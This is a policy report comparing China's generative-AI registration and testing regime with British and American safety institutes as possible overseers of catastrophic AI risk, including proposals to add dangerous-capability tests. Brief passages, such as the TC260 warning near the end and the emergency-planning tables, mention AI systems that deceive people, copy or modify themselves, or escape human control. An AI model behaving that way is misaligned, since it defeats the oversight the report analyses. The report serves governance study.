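# Whether China's AI content regulators or Western safety institutes could more readily oversee catastrophic AI risk

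## What would it mean to redirect a content regulator to catastrophic AI risk?

Chinese law requires a company to test a chatbot against national standards and register it with a regulator before offering it to the public. Britain and the United States have government institutes that test the most capable models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. These institutes can report the dangers they find to the company and the government, but they cannot stop a model's release.

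The Chinese procedure mainly checks what a chatbot says. Some researchers argue that China could use the same system to oversee catastrophic risk, while some politicians in London and Washington want to give legal force to the testing their institutes already do. Either change would be a conversion, in which an existing institution takes on a new purpose through a change to its mandate, staff, tests or legal powers.

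### The bodies concerned

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the country's main regulator of online content and of AI services open to the public. It is closely tied to the Communist Party's propaganda apparatus, though accounts differ on how. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) places it directly under the Central Propaganda Department. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, it answers to the Party's Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, and its director, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the propaganda department. China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, writes the technical standards that companies follow when they register. The main one is GB/T 45654-2025, the Basic Security Requirements, which took effect in November 2025. Its drafters included Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, universities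 and state technical bodies.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), founded in 2023, tests the most powerful models before their release. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, does similar work inside the Department of Commerce. Both are safety institutes, meaning government bodies that evaluate advanced AI, and both rely on developers to cooperate.

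Unlike the testing bodies in Britain and the United States, which lack powers, the EU AI Office supervises general-purpose models under a law, the EU's AI Act. The office is part of the European Commission, and the Act places binding duties on providers whose models carry "systemic risk". A provider may show that it meets those duties by following a voluntary Code of Practice or in some other way (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*).

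### Content security, catastrophic risk and the word *anquan*

Content security is the aim of keeping illegal, politically forbidden or socially harmful material out of online services and AI outputs. An appendix to the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) lists 31 risks to be covered. Eight concern "socialist core values", starting with incitement to subvert state power, and nine concern discrimination. Five are commercial violations such as the theft of trade secrets, seven are injuries to other people's rights, and the last two are inaccuracy and unreliability in sensitive services such as medical information. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that translated the standard, judged in its preface to the earlier *Draft for Feedback* that the draft dealt with some cybersecurity concerns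 but was mostly about content the Party finds objectionable, in which it included pornography, defamation and copyright infringement as well as criticism of one-party rule. "Censorship" is therefore too narrow a word for the list, much of which would look familiar to a Western platform's moderation team.

Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that an AI system causes or enables mass casualties or comparable damage. Zhang and colleagues set the threshold at dozens of casualties or billions of dollars of damage, which they say is consistent with the top tier of China's natural disaster plan and with California's law on frontier models (general-purpose models among the most capable of their time). They consider two ways a catastrophe could happen. A model might give malicious people the knowledge to build weapons of mass destruction, or people might lose control of a system, so that it acts outside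 human direction and they cannot reliably stop or correct it.

The 31 listed risks don't explicitly include either route. The nearest entries are the promotion of terrorism and content that endangers national security, and both concern the message of a text. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something catastrophic or substantially help someone do it, whatever the tone of its answers. The Chinese standard also accepts a model if at least 90 percent of its sampled answers are free of the listed risks. That threshold may be sensible for defamation, but it is far too low for questions about a pathogen, where it could allow one usable answer in ten.

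The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) hides some of this difference because it means both "safety" and "security". GB/T 45654-2025 uses "security" in its own English title, but CSET's translators preferred "safety", reasoning that the text deals mainly with accidents and unforeseen problems and less with deliberate abuse. English is one of the few languages that separate the two ideas, according to the Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025). The piece appeared the week the British institute changed the "Safety" in its name to "Security", and the Center worried that the new name reflected a narrowing of focus.

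Because *anquan* can mean either safety or security, a Chinese agency already responsible for AI *anquan* could take on the risks of AI helping people build weapons or escaping human control without changing its stated mission. The ambiguity can also mislead outside readers, since a promise to strengthen AI *anquan* may mean only tighter control of speech. China Media Project calls key parts of the official idea of AI safety "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". A document that lists specific catastrophic risks is better evidence of interest in preventing them. TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework lists nuclear, biological and chemical misuse and the loss of human control, and Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the second version, issued in September 2025, treats catastrophic risks in more depth than the first. However, the Framework is not binding.

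### Six parts of regulatory capacity

A state needs more than a law and a laboratory to make a developer reduce a catastrophic risk. Regulatory capacity has six parts, and an institution can have some without the others.

1. Legal authority is a rule that lets officials demand tests, information or a delay. CAC has one in Article 17 of China's 2023 measures on generative AI. A draft would have sent every public generative AI service to CAC for a security assessment, but the final text, as Library of Congress (2023) reports, confines the duty to services "with public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities". The trigger is thus influence over the public. How dangerous a model is does not enter into it.

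2. Administrative procedure is the routine that turns authority into decisions: forms, deadlines, a fixed moment at which someone must say yes. China's registration is such a routine. The United States has the beginnings of one without the authority. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to design a framework under which developers may give the government up to 30 days' access to a new model, and, as MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes, it expressly rules out mandatory licensing. The White House finalised the framework in August but had not released it by the time of CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* in September.

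3. Technical skill means people who can design a dangerous-capability evaluation, run it and judge the result. Money is a rough guide to it. Britain announced a further £120 million for UK AISI in October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. CAISI gets about $10 million a year, if one trusts Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*, an aggregator's report that also gives the center a new name. Even the best-funded team works in what Carnegie Endowment considers a relatively immature field of measurement, in China and everywhere else.

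4. Access to models is the chance to examine a system in enough depth, and early enough, to learn something. Agreement can secure it as well as law. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI all let CAISI evaluate advanced models, and Asia Society sees no comparable integration of outside evaluators into the Chinese laboratories. What a company grants by agreement it can also withdraw.

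5. Sanctions count only if firms fear them. A Chinese company without registration loses its home market. California's frontier law carries a maximum penalty of $1 million and New York's, from 2027, up to $3 million for repeat violations, which is little beside models that cost billions to train. Timing matters too. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, so an order to withdraw it comes too late once copies have spread.

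6. Political mandate is the backing of leaders who will stand by the overseer when a powerful company objects. Xi Jinping told the Politburo in April 2025 that China should build systems for early risk warning and emergency response. In Britain, as 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* records, Prime Minister Andy Burnham has set up a Cabinet committee on AI under his own chairmanship, yet he still only asks companies to be transparent. In the United States the White House pushed out a new head of CAISI four days into the job in April 2026. The Democrats who won both houses of Congress in November may take a different line: Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite an exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice.

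Asia Society uses a different breakdown, with five functions: technical evaluation, national-security review, industrial policy, diplomacy and political authorization. That suits its question of who could negotiate with whom. Diplomacy matters less for overseeing a developer, and it helps to separate the power to demand a test, the routine for conducting one and the penalty for failing it.

Skill, sanctions and a mandate cannot substitute for one another. A skilled institute that cannot impose sanctions can still publish its findings, but only if its mandate allows it. Asia Society writes that officials reportedly told CAISI in June 2026 to stop publishing its evaluations for the time being. A regulator that can impose sanctions but lacks skill is weaker than it looks, because it will end up approving whatever test results the company chooses to submit.

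### What "converts more readily" means

We can compare China's content regulators and Western safety institutes fairly exactly by asking which of the six parts each lacks for overseeing catastrophic risk, and how much time, new law, new staff and political change it would take to supply them. The one that needs less can be converted more readily.

These obstacles can't be combined into a single measure. TC260 can revise a standard without going to a legislature. In Washington, even CAISI's existence has no basis in statute. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill to give it one, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), and a separate bill for compulsory reviews before release reached the House only in November. Staffing is a different problem, since neither a party directive nor an act of parliament produces people who know how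 to test a frontier model. Asia Society points out that this knowledge ultimately rests with small teams inside the leading companies, so governments on both sides have to recruit from the firms they would oversee or learn from them.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a House of Commons report, stresses that UK AISI "is not a regulator". Rather than convert the institute into one, the committee wants a separate body with power to delay or prohibit deployment, while the institute continues to supply the technical evidence, as Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* explains. The new regulator would still require time, legislation and staff, and it would be useless without the institute's work, so a fair comparison counts the two together. If CAC relied on outside laboratories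 for its tests, the comparison should count those laboratories too.

CAC might take on catastrophic risk quickly but oversee it badly, or let political aims crowd out the new task. Its current rules also exclude research and companies' internal use of models, where a loss of control could begin before any public launch. Britain is limited because firms in the United States and China develop most of the strongest models, which the Commons committee concedes are beyond British jurisdiction. A British regulator could keep a model off the British market but do little about it elsewhere.

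Three answers to the comparison are in circulation.

On one view, China is ahead because it already has legal authority and a working procedure, and would only have to add new tests. This view draws on a proposal by Zhang and colleagues, who do not rank the two systems themselves. They propose making registration depend on dangerous-capability evaluations and on a frontier safety policy, which is a developer's written commitment to run such evaluations and apply stated safeguards when a model crosses a threshold.

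Others would argue that the safety institutes are closer to being able to oversee catastrophic risk, because expertise is scarcer than law and a determined legislature can act faster than a government can assemble a team of evaluators. The Commons committee partly agrees. It writes that AI safety "cannot be managed" unless the government can assemble the right skills, but it also regards the missing powers as critical.

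A final possibility is that neither side is ahead, because in both systems the people who understand the models work in different institutions from the officials who can give orders. Asia Society calls this the "expertise-authority gap" and finds it in both Washington and Beijing.

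## How does China test and register AI services today?

Before a Chinese company opens a chatbot to the public, it has to show regulators its test results, its list of blocked words and an account of its training data, and let them try the model. A provincial office of the CAC reviews the application first, and the central CAC makes the final decision. Very little of this procedure appears in the law. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from a technical standard, local government guides and lawyers who have taken clients through it.

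### What the law requires

CAC and six other state bodies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services on 10 July 2023, and they took effect on 15 August. Article 4 lists providers' duties to the public, from upholding "Core Socialist Values" to improving accuracy (translation in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, 2023). The 31 risks in the Basic Security Requirements correspond almost item by item to Article 4.

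Article 17 triggers registration by requiring a security assessment and an algorithm filing for services with influence over the public. The Measures do not define that influence or set a minimum number of users. For *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, the pseudonymous analyst Bit Wise interviewed Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024 and found that the requirement generally applied to every chatbot and image generator open to the public. Some industry insiders said that it also applied to products meant only for business customers.

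### Algorithm filing is not the same as registration

Article 17 mentions only algorithm filing, an older procedure that China introduced in March 2022 for recommendation algorithms. A company enters its details on a CAC website, waits for CAC to accept them, and then describes its algorithm and attaches a self-assessment. The 2022 rules let the company file up to ten working days after the service starts, so the procedure was never meant as a check before launch. Lawyers told Bit Wise that filing is largely a formality. A model can also be filed more than once. Baidu, for example, filed its Ernie model separately as a consumer service and as technology for business clients.

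In 2023 the CAC began running a second, much harder registration procedure alongside it, for generative AI only. This is the one that matters for overseeing AI models, because officials themselves test the model, sometimes over several rounds. No regulation specific to this procedure existed when the lawyers spoke, and one of them said that "practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later."

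A company that builds its product on another company's registered model can use a simpler process called *dengji*. The Guangzhou Municipal Government's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for local firms, exempts these companies from the safety assessment report, and local CAC offices handle the listing. English sources often translate both *dengji* and the fuller process as "registration", so the two counts that CAC publishes are easy to confuse.

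### From finished chatbot to public launch

Redleaf, a hypothetical Guangzhou company, has trained its own language model and built a chatbot on it. Because the model is new, Redleaf cannot use *dengji* and needs full registration.

Redleaf would normally complete the algorithm filing, then get the registration form from the CAC office for Guangdong province. Some of Bit Wise's sources said that companies apply on their own initiative, while others said that the CAC asks them to apply after seeing the algorithm filing.

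Next, Redleaf assembles the documents listed in the Guangzhou Municipal Government guide. It describes its product, algorithm, training data and content moderation. It also includes its safety assessment report, user agreement, privacy policy, rules for the workers who labelled its data, list of blocked keywords and test questions. Officials therefore see both the company's test results and the questions it used.

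Redleaf also has to create two kinds of test account, one with its extra moderation switched on and one without. A filter can make a chatbot look safe by blocking bad answers that the model still produces. A reviewer can detect this by comparing the two accounts.

The provincial office reads the documents and runs its own technical test. If the office is dissatisfied, Redleaf corrects the paperwork or adjusts the model and submits again. Once satisfied, the office passes the application to the central CAC, which reviews the documents again and carries out a technical review. If Redleaf passes, it receives a registration number, which it can display on its website and app. If it fails the central review, it has to start the registration again.

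### What the Basic Security Requirements demand

Redleaf would use GB/T 45654-2025 for its own assessment. The "T" marks a recommended standard, so it does not bind companies the way the Measures do. However, its introduction lists registration among its uses, and a company that ignored the standard would have little else to show a reviewer. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation of the final text, gives all the figures.

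Before testing, Redleaf has to build a library of at least 10,000 keywords and a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks. It also needs 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The minimum for each risk depends on the group it belongs to.

| Group of risks | Number | Examples | Test questions per risk | Keywords per risk | "Should refuse" questions per risk |
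|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of socialist core values | 8 | Separatism, ethnic hatred, pornography, false and harmful information | 50 | 200 | 20 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By belief, region, age, occupation or health | 50 | 100 | 20 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, unfair competition | 20 | No minimum | No minimum |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, invasion of privacy, harm to health | 20 | No minimum | No minimum |
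| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers | 20 | No minimum | No minimum |

The weighting shows that the drafters cared most about political and discriminatory content. The standard requires more questions per risk for this content than for any other, and it requires keywords and refusals only for this content. The company must update the keywords at least weekly and the questions at least monthly.

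Redleaf then samples its data and the model's answers.

| What Redleaf checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items for each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of each type | At least 98% acceptable |
| Model answers, checked by people | 1,000 questions | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
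| Model answers, checked by software | 1,000 questions | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |

Training data must reach a pass rate of 96 percent when people check it and 98 percent when software does. A model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it ought to refuse. Press reports often give the 96 and 95 percent figures without these details.

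Both figures also come from Appendix B, which describes methods of assessment. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (2025), the Chinese original, labels that appendix as informative, which CSET translates as "for reference". The main text sets only two numerical limits on content. One is the 90 percent floor for model answers. The other bars Redleaf from using a source of training data, such as a website or an open dataset, if more than 5 percent of its content is "illegal and unhealthy". Redleaf has to check this before it collects the data and again afterwards.

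Without the limit on refusals of harmless questions, a company could pass by making its chatbot refuse anything political. The "should answer" questions cover China's political system, beliefs, history, ethnic groups and heroic martyrs, as well as gender, age and health. The model has to discuss these subjects without producing forbidden content, and building a model that can do this is harder than blocking a list of topics.

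The 90 percent mark is both stricter and looser than it looks. It is stricter because the standard defines model-generated content as the model's direct output, before any other processing, so Redleaf can't reach the mark by adding a filter. Its users get filtered answers, so they should see fewer bad ones than appeared in the test.

It is looser because the mark is an average over all 31 risks. Suppose that 50 of Redleaf's 2,000 questions concern incitement to subvert state power. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about 25 of them. If the model answered all 25 badly and everything else well, it would still score 97.5 percent. The refusal test has the same weakness. If 20 of its 500 questions concerned one risk, a sample of 300 would contain about 12 of them, and a model that failed those 12 but refused the rest would still refuse 96 percent. A reviewer would be very unlikely to approve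 such a chatbot, but would have to reject it on their own judgement because its scores would be high enough to pass.

Large parts of the standard cover security and operations rather than the model's answers. Redleaf has to inspect its software for security holes and its model for backdoors, keep its training systems separate from the ones that serve users, employ enough staff to monitor the service, and suspend users who keep entering illegal material. An assessor would check most of these points by reading records and a few by interviewing staff.

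After an important model update, the company has to organise a new assessment, but it may do so in-house. CAC recorded just one change to an existing registration in September and October 2026. Chinese companies update their models far more often than that, so most updates probably reach the public without a new central review. CSET doubts that regulators can enforce the stricter parts of the standard, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release new versions quickly.

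### Who does the testing

The company is responsible for most of the testing. It writes the questions, draws the sample, judges the answers and reports the score. It may pay an outside laboratory to do this, and the standard is intended as a reference for both third-party evaluators and officials.

It is less clear what CAC's own reviewers test. They have published no list of questions, though every insider who spoke to Bit Wise expected content security to come first. Some lawyers said that CAC had handed the testing to outside agencies, but nobody could name the agencies. The state technical bodies that helped draft the standard, such as the China Electronics Standardization Institute and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, are plausible candidates, but their role in drafting it does not prove that they test models for CAC.

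Practice also seems to differ between provinces. Some of the lawyers' accounts describe provincial offices testing models themselves, while others describe offices that only forwarded documents to Beijing. The Guangzhou guide describes a technical test in Guangdong followed by a second review at the central level. Elsewhere, the central CAC may be the only official body that examines the model.

It is unknown how many people do this work, which matters because the workload is heavy. CAC approved 133 services in September and October 2026, or more than three per working day, and each approval should have involved both a document review and a technical review. CAC also had to handle applications that failed or were sent back for changes. In 2024, when the numbers were far smaller, one lawyer said that CAC was already struggling to keep up and was thinking of reserving the full procedure for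 high-risk models. In August of that year, CAC's director, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to streamline registration and lower its cost to companies.

The *dengji* route has since reduced the central office's workload. The lawyer said CAC was considering sorting products by risk, but this route sorts them by whether they use a model that CAC has already approved.

### How long it takes and how many services pass

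In Beijing, an application took two months on average by February 2026, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026), which reported on a city government press conference. Officials there credited one-to-one guidance for applicants. The government was advertising its own service, however, and some companies may have waited much longer than the average. The figure also comes from the city with the most experience, which had 30 percent of all registered models according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* (2026).

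The national register has grown quickly. Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List* records 302 services at the end of 2024, and MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports 748 a year later. The latest count, in the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC)'s *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), is 1,245 services on 31 October 2026. CAC thus approved more services in the first ten months of 2026 than in all of 2025.

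A further 955 applications had completed *dengji* by the same date, and this lighter route is now growing faster than full registration. 钛媒体's *国家网信办：截至6月30日，累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) reported 68 new applications in May and June, and 第一财经's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) reported 133 in July and August. Another 224 were added in September and October. New full registrations rose only from 120 to 124 to 133 over the same periods.

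These totals don't show how hard it is to pass, because CAC publishes only its approvals. The Chinese technology outlet 36kr estimated in May 2024 that China had 305 models, of which about 45 percent had registered. Bit Wise points out that this isn't a pass rate, because 60 of the models came from academic institutions that may never have wanted to offer them to the public. One lawyer thought it was barely possible to fail, since a company that doesn't pass can adjust its model and try again. But a small company could run out of money while making repeated changes, and no statistic would record that as a failure.

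Local governments may not be neutral either. Beijing presents its number of registered models as an economic achievement and boasts of ranking first in the country. A provincial CAC office that coaches local companies through the procedure may help them build safer products or write better applications, and the published figures don't show which.

### Can CAC hold a product back?

Two scholars of Chinese AI policy quoted in Bit Wise's article disagreed about whether registration amounts to licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang reported that, according to lawyers, many companies only had to file their security assessments with a local CAC office and did not need a licence. Matt Sheehan argued that officials had turned registration into something close to a licence by withholding acceptance until a model satisfied them.

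Sheehan's account fits the evidence better for a company with its own model. Under the Guangzhou guide, officials test such a model at two levels and issue a number only if it passes both. Zhang's description is closer to the *dengji* route, although even there an official has to approve the listing.

Chatbot releases in 2023 support the same conclusion. Baidu unveiled its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March but did not open it to the general public until the end of August, two weeks after the Interim Measures took effect. Other Chinese companies opened their chatbots at about the same time. The companies waited even though they had working products and strong commercial reasons to release them, because ChatGPT had been available abroad since November 2022.

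The waiting began before the Measures took effect, so CAC could evidently delay a whole class of products using an old rule and a draft of a new one. It had published the draft on 10 April. The old rule, from 2018, provided for a security assessment of new internet technologies in general, which is why some lawyers called the emerging procedure "security assessment 2.0" in the summer of 2023.

App stores added to the pressure. The lawyers 解 and 赵 (2023), in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*, report that on 31 July a leading app store operator removed nearly 100 apps offering services related to ChatGPT. The operator told developers that they lacked the licences required in China and specifically mentioned one from the industry ministry, so CAC was not the only authority involved. The episode shows that a private company that controls distribution will remove unapproved products without waiting for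 an order on each one.

The delays are good evidence about public launches but not about earlier stages of development, because companies could keep training and improving their models while they waited. It is also unclear how often CAC refused a company that summer, because outsiders could not have distinguished a company waiting for the final rules from one whose chatbot had failed a test.

### Enforcement after launch

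Companies still have obligations after registration. Article 14 of the Measures requires a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating it, remove it, retrain the model and report the matter. Under Article 19, officials who inspect a service can demand technical help and an explanation of its training data, labelling rules and algorithms. Lawyers said that CAC stays in contact with companies after launch, much as it does with social media platforms.

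CAC also runs special campaigns that each target one problem for several months. The first phase of its 2026 campaign against AI misuse dealt with more than 14,000 AI products and removed more than 6 million items of illegal content, according to 植德律师事务所's *人工智能月刊* (2026), a law firm's monthly digest. When that phase ended in July, the two registers together held only about 1,600 services and applications. Even if the campaign had caught every registered product, more than 12,000 of the offending products would have been on neither register.

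This gap may mean that thousands of products reached the public without the approval they needed, in which case the check before launch works poorly. Or CAC may be counting small tools and add-ons that never had to register. Either way, the campaign shows that CAC can find and act against AI products on a large scale after release.

The Chinese term for what happened to the 14,000 products, *chuzhi*, means only that officials dealt with them. It can cover an order to make corrections, a summons to meet with regulators, a suspension or a removal from app stores. The total does not separate these measures and includes no figure for fines.

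The Measures set no fines of their own. Under Article 21, officials penalise violations using other laws, chiefly those on cybersecurity, data and personal information. Where those laws don't cover a violation, officials can issue a warning, criticise the company publicly or order it to make corrections, and they can suspend the service if the company refuses or the case is serious. The revised Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, raised the maximum fine for the most serious violations to 10 million yuan, or about $1.4 million. A fine of that size would hurt a start-up like Redleaf, but a large technology company would have more to fear from a suspension.

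Criminal law is the last resort. In January 2026, a Chinese court heard the appeal in a case that 植德律师事务所's *人工智能月刊* (2026) lists as the country's first in which an AI service provider received a criminal sentence over pornographic content.

It is not known how evenly officials apply these penalties across the country. Provincial offices do much of the daily work, and the lawyers who spoke in 2024 warned that the procedure varied between companies and changed within a few months. The national total of 14,000 products does not show whether a chatbot that would be suspended in one province would prompt only a private phone call in another.

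## How could catastrophic-risk tests be added to China's registration system?

Redleaf's application already contains a safety assessment report, the questions used for it and accounts that let officials try the model. Companies have to show before launch that their chatbots avoid 31 kinds of bad content, so CAC could ask for evidence about weapons and loss of control in the same application. It would not have to create a review process or persuade companies to take part in one.

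### A procedure that regulators have reused before

Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, argued more generally that China's algorithm registry is "regulatory scaffolding" that makes each new rule easier to build, whatever the rule is about. China created the registry for recommendation algorithms, but its standard form could be used by any later rule. Two sets of rules had already reused it. The November 2022 rules on "deep synthesis", the official term for AI-generated or AI-altered media, required companies to file in the registry, and so did the April 2023 draft rules on generative AI.

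Officials also learn by running such a system. When CAC staff first met companies to discuss their algorithms, they reportedly "displayed little understanding of the technical details", and the companies resorted to metaphors. Sheehan thought these meetings were awkward but probably necessary, because regulators learned what they did not know and whom they might hire.

Regulators can also change the rules quickly. CAC and two ministries finished the deep synthesis rules five days before ChatGPT came out. CAC decided they did not suit chatbots and published a new draft less than five months later. Regulators could add a catastrophic-risk requirement in the same way.

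But that draft required training data and generated content to be "true and accurate", which no developer of language models could guarantee. Chinese scholars and companies debated it vigorously, and the final Measures were much less restrictive. Companies might persuade regulators to weaken a demanding test for dangerous capabilities in the same way. Adding a requirement to an existing procedure is easy, but the requirement may still be technically unsound, and Sheehan himself was unsure whether the information in the registry would be useful.

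His argument fits full registration, in which officials test the model themselves, better than the registry he was writing about.

### The proposal: one more document and one more set of tests

Zhang and colleagues apply this general argument by proposing two new conditions for registration. A company would have to keep a frontier safety policy alongside the documents it already prepares, and its model would have to pass catastrophic-risk evaluations as well as the existing content tests.

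At a minimum, the policy would name several thresholds of dangerous capability above the model's current level and the safeguards the company will add when a model reaches each one. Moderate risks might call for stronger filters or tighter limits on who can use the model, while severe risks might require the company to pause deployment. Writing this down early matters because a company with a finished model and a launch date has strong reasons to decide that the danger is tolerable.

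Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers might run the Shanghai AI Laboratory's frontier risk evaluations on every new frontier model and report the results. In July 2025 the laboratory, a government-backed research institution, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a template safety policy covering cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control. It uses "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" to mark unacceptable risk. CAC could therefore start from Chinese tests and a Chinese template, which should be easier to defend in Beijing than a policy borrowed from an American company.

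Voluntary promises have not produced these policies. Twenty companies agreed at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks, but Zhang and colleagues report that eight had not done so by December 2025, including all three Chinese signatories, MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.AI. Yet CSET's translation of the Basic Security Requirements lists MiniMax and 01.AI among the drafting organisations. Both companies helped write detailed content rules but did not keep their promise on catastrophic risk, which is a good reason to make publication compulsory. It may also be a reason to be wary of letting companies help draft the rules.

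Kodama, who co-wrote the proposal, argues that if the Chinese state can make companies prove their models safe against 31 content risks, it can also make them write a safety policy and run some tests for help with biological weapons. It is hard to dispute that companies would comply, since they already maintain thousands of test questions and keywords to satisfy CAC, and few would give up the Chinese market to avoid another report. The argument is much weaker evidence that CAC could judge the report. An official can recognise a forbidden slogan by reading it, but needs specialist help to decide whether an answer about culturing a pathogen would work.

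### How the proposal fits China's emergency system

China's Emergency Response Law divides disaster management into four phases. Zhang and colleagues assign measures to each phase, and the two additions to registration would cover part of the first two phases.

| Phase | Measures that Zhang and colleagues suggest | Would the change to registration provide them? |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention and preparedness | Safety policies with thresholds, information-sharing between companies, channels for reporting to government, common benchmarks | The policies, and perhaps the benchmarks |
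| Monitoring and early warning | Regular dangerous-capability evaluations, checks for suspicious user requests, searches by computing providers for AI systems copying themselves | The evaluations before launch |
| Response and rescue | Rapid fixes, suspension of public and internal access, reports to authorities | No |
| Recovery and reconstruction | Investigations that do not seek to assign blame, revised policies, emergency exercises | No |

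The mapping has political value because an official who wanted dangerous-capability tests could present them as carrying out existing policy, without having to defend a foreign idea. China has used the four phases for natural disasters, severe accidents and public health incidents. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 listed AI security incidents with earthquakes and infectious diseases, and TC260 adopted the same four phases in its September 2025 guidelines on emergencies in generative AI services.

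None of this, however, obliges a company to run such a test. The TC260 guidelines are only guidance, and they cover a broad range of incidents, from cyberattacks to tampering with a model. Zhang and colleagues compare capability evaluations to the seismic monitoring behind China's earthquake warnings. The comparison works for timing but less well for independence, because companies would run most of the evaluations on their own models.

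### What Redleaf would submit, and who would judge it

Suppose CAC adopts the proposal and Redleaf's next model is powerful enough to fall under it. Zhang and colleagues specify the safety policy and the evaluations. CAC would probably need the other additions in this table to make those two work.

| Part of the application | Today | Addition | Who could judge the addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the model | Product, algorithm and training data | Evidence on whether it counts as a frontier model | CAC, using figures from Redleaf |
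| Safety documents | Moderation plan, labelling rules, user agreement and privacy policy | Frontier safety policy | CAC for completeness, specialists for substance |
| Safety assessment report | Results for 31 content risks | Results of dangerous-capability evaluations | An outside laboratory or a new specialist unit |
| Test questions | Content and refusal questions | Secure access to the dangerous-capability tasks and the model's answers | The same laboratory or unit |
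| Test accounts | One with extra moderation and one without | Access to a version that does not refuse dangerous requests | The same laboratory or unit |
| Emergency planning | A plan for security incidents | Whom to notify when a model reaches a threshold | CAC and the emergency authorities |

The test questions would need to be handled differently from the rest of the file. Redleaf now sends its question list to a provincial office, which carries little risk when the questions are about history or defamation. But a file showing which questions about nerve agents produced useful answers would be dangerous, so as few offices as possible should hold a copy.

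CAC would also need a separate rule for passing, because a model could reach the 90 percent average while failing every question about biological weapons. A company can usually train a chatbot to stop repeating a slogan, but removing knowledge that helps with a weapon may also make the model less useful to biologists. So even with a separate score, CAC would often have to decide whether Redleaf's safeguards were strong enough for a model it knew was dangerous.

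Zhang and colleagues do not say who would set the thresholds. Developers could set their own, as California's law allows, or regulators could require particular safeguards at particular levels. Developer-set thresholds would be easier for CAC to administer, but Redleaf could choose thresholds so high that its models never reached them. If regulators set the thresholds, CAC would have to decide for itself how much biological or cyber capability is too much.

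The proposal doesn't assign the judging to any institution either. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* (2024), a survey of government-linked Chinese bodies that do similar work to Western safety institutes, suggests two candidates. One is the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank that has evaluated AI systems as a third party since 2018. It belongs to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, so CAC would depend on another ministry's staff. The other is the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which has built a benchmark that covers whether models help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Failing a leading company could conflict with the laboratory's main purpose, which is to support the Chinese AI industry.

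CAC could keep the number of tests small, since most registered services probably do not run on their own frontier models. *Dengji* already lets a company rely on the approval of someone else's model. In February 2024, TC260's technical document required any provider using a third party's foundation model to choose a registered one, though the main text of the later national standard omits this requirement. If CAC enforced the same principle, one thorough evaluation of a foundation model could cover the many chatbots built on it, at least until someone modified the model.

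Zhang and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses. Safety policies deal best with risks that people can anticipate and measure, so they may miss the most novel ones. They also depend on good evaluations, sensible thresholds and companies that keep their word. When company self-audits are combined with government oversight, officials may impose rigid requirements and companies may conceal or underreport problems. Underreporting seems the greater danger in registration, because Redleaf would run the tests and write the report itself, and would lose its launch date if the results were bad.

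### The warning that TC260 added and then removed

TC260 has already tried to put catastrophic risk into the standard behind registration. Its technical document of 29 February 2024 required providers to pay close attention to the long-term risks of generative AI. They had to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to focus on dangers such as the use of AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons.

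Zhang and colleagues place the passage in a draft, and *Chinese AISI Counterparts* places it in an "initial draft", but the translated texts show a different sequence.

| Date | Version | Long-term risks mentioned? |
|---|---|---|
| 11 October 2023 | First draft of the technical document | No |
| 29 February 2024 | Technical document as issued, TC260-003 | Yes |
| 17 May 2024 | Draft of the national standard | No |
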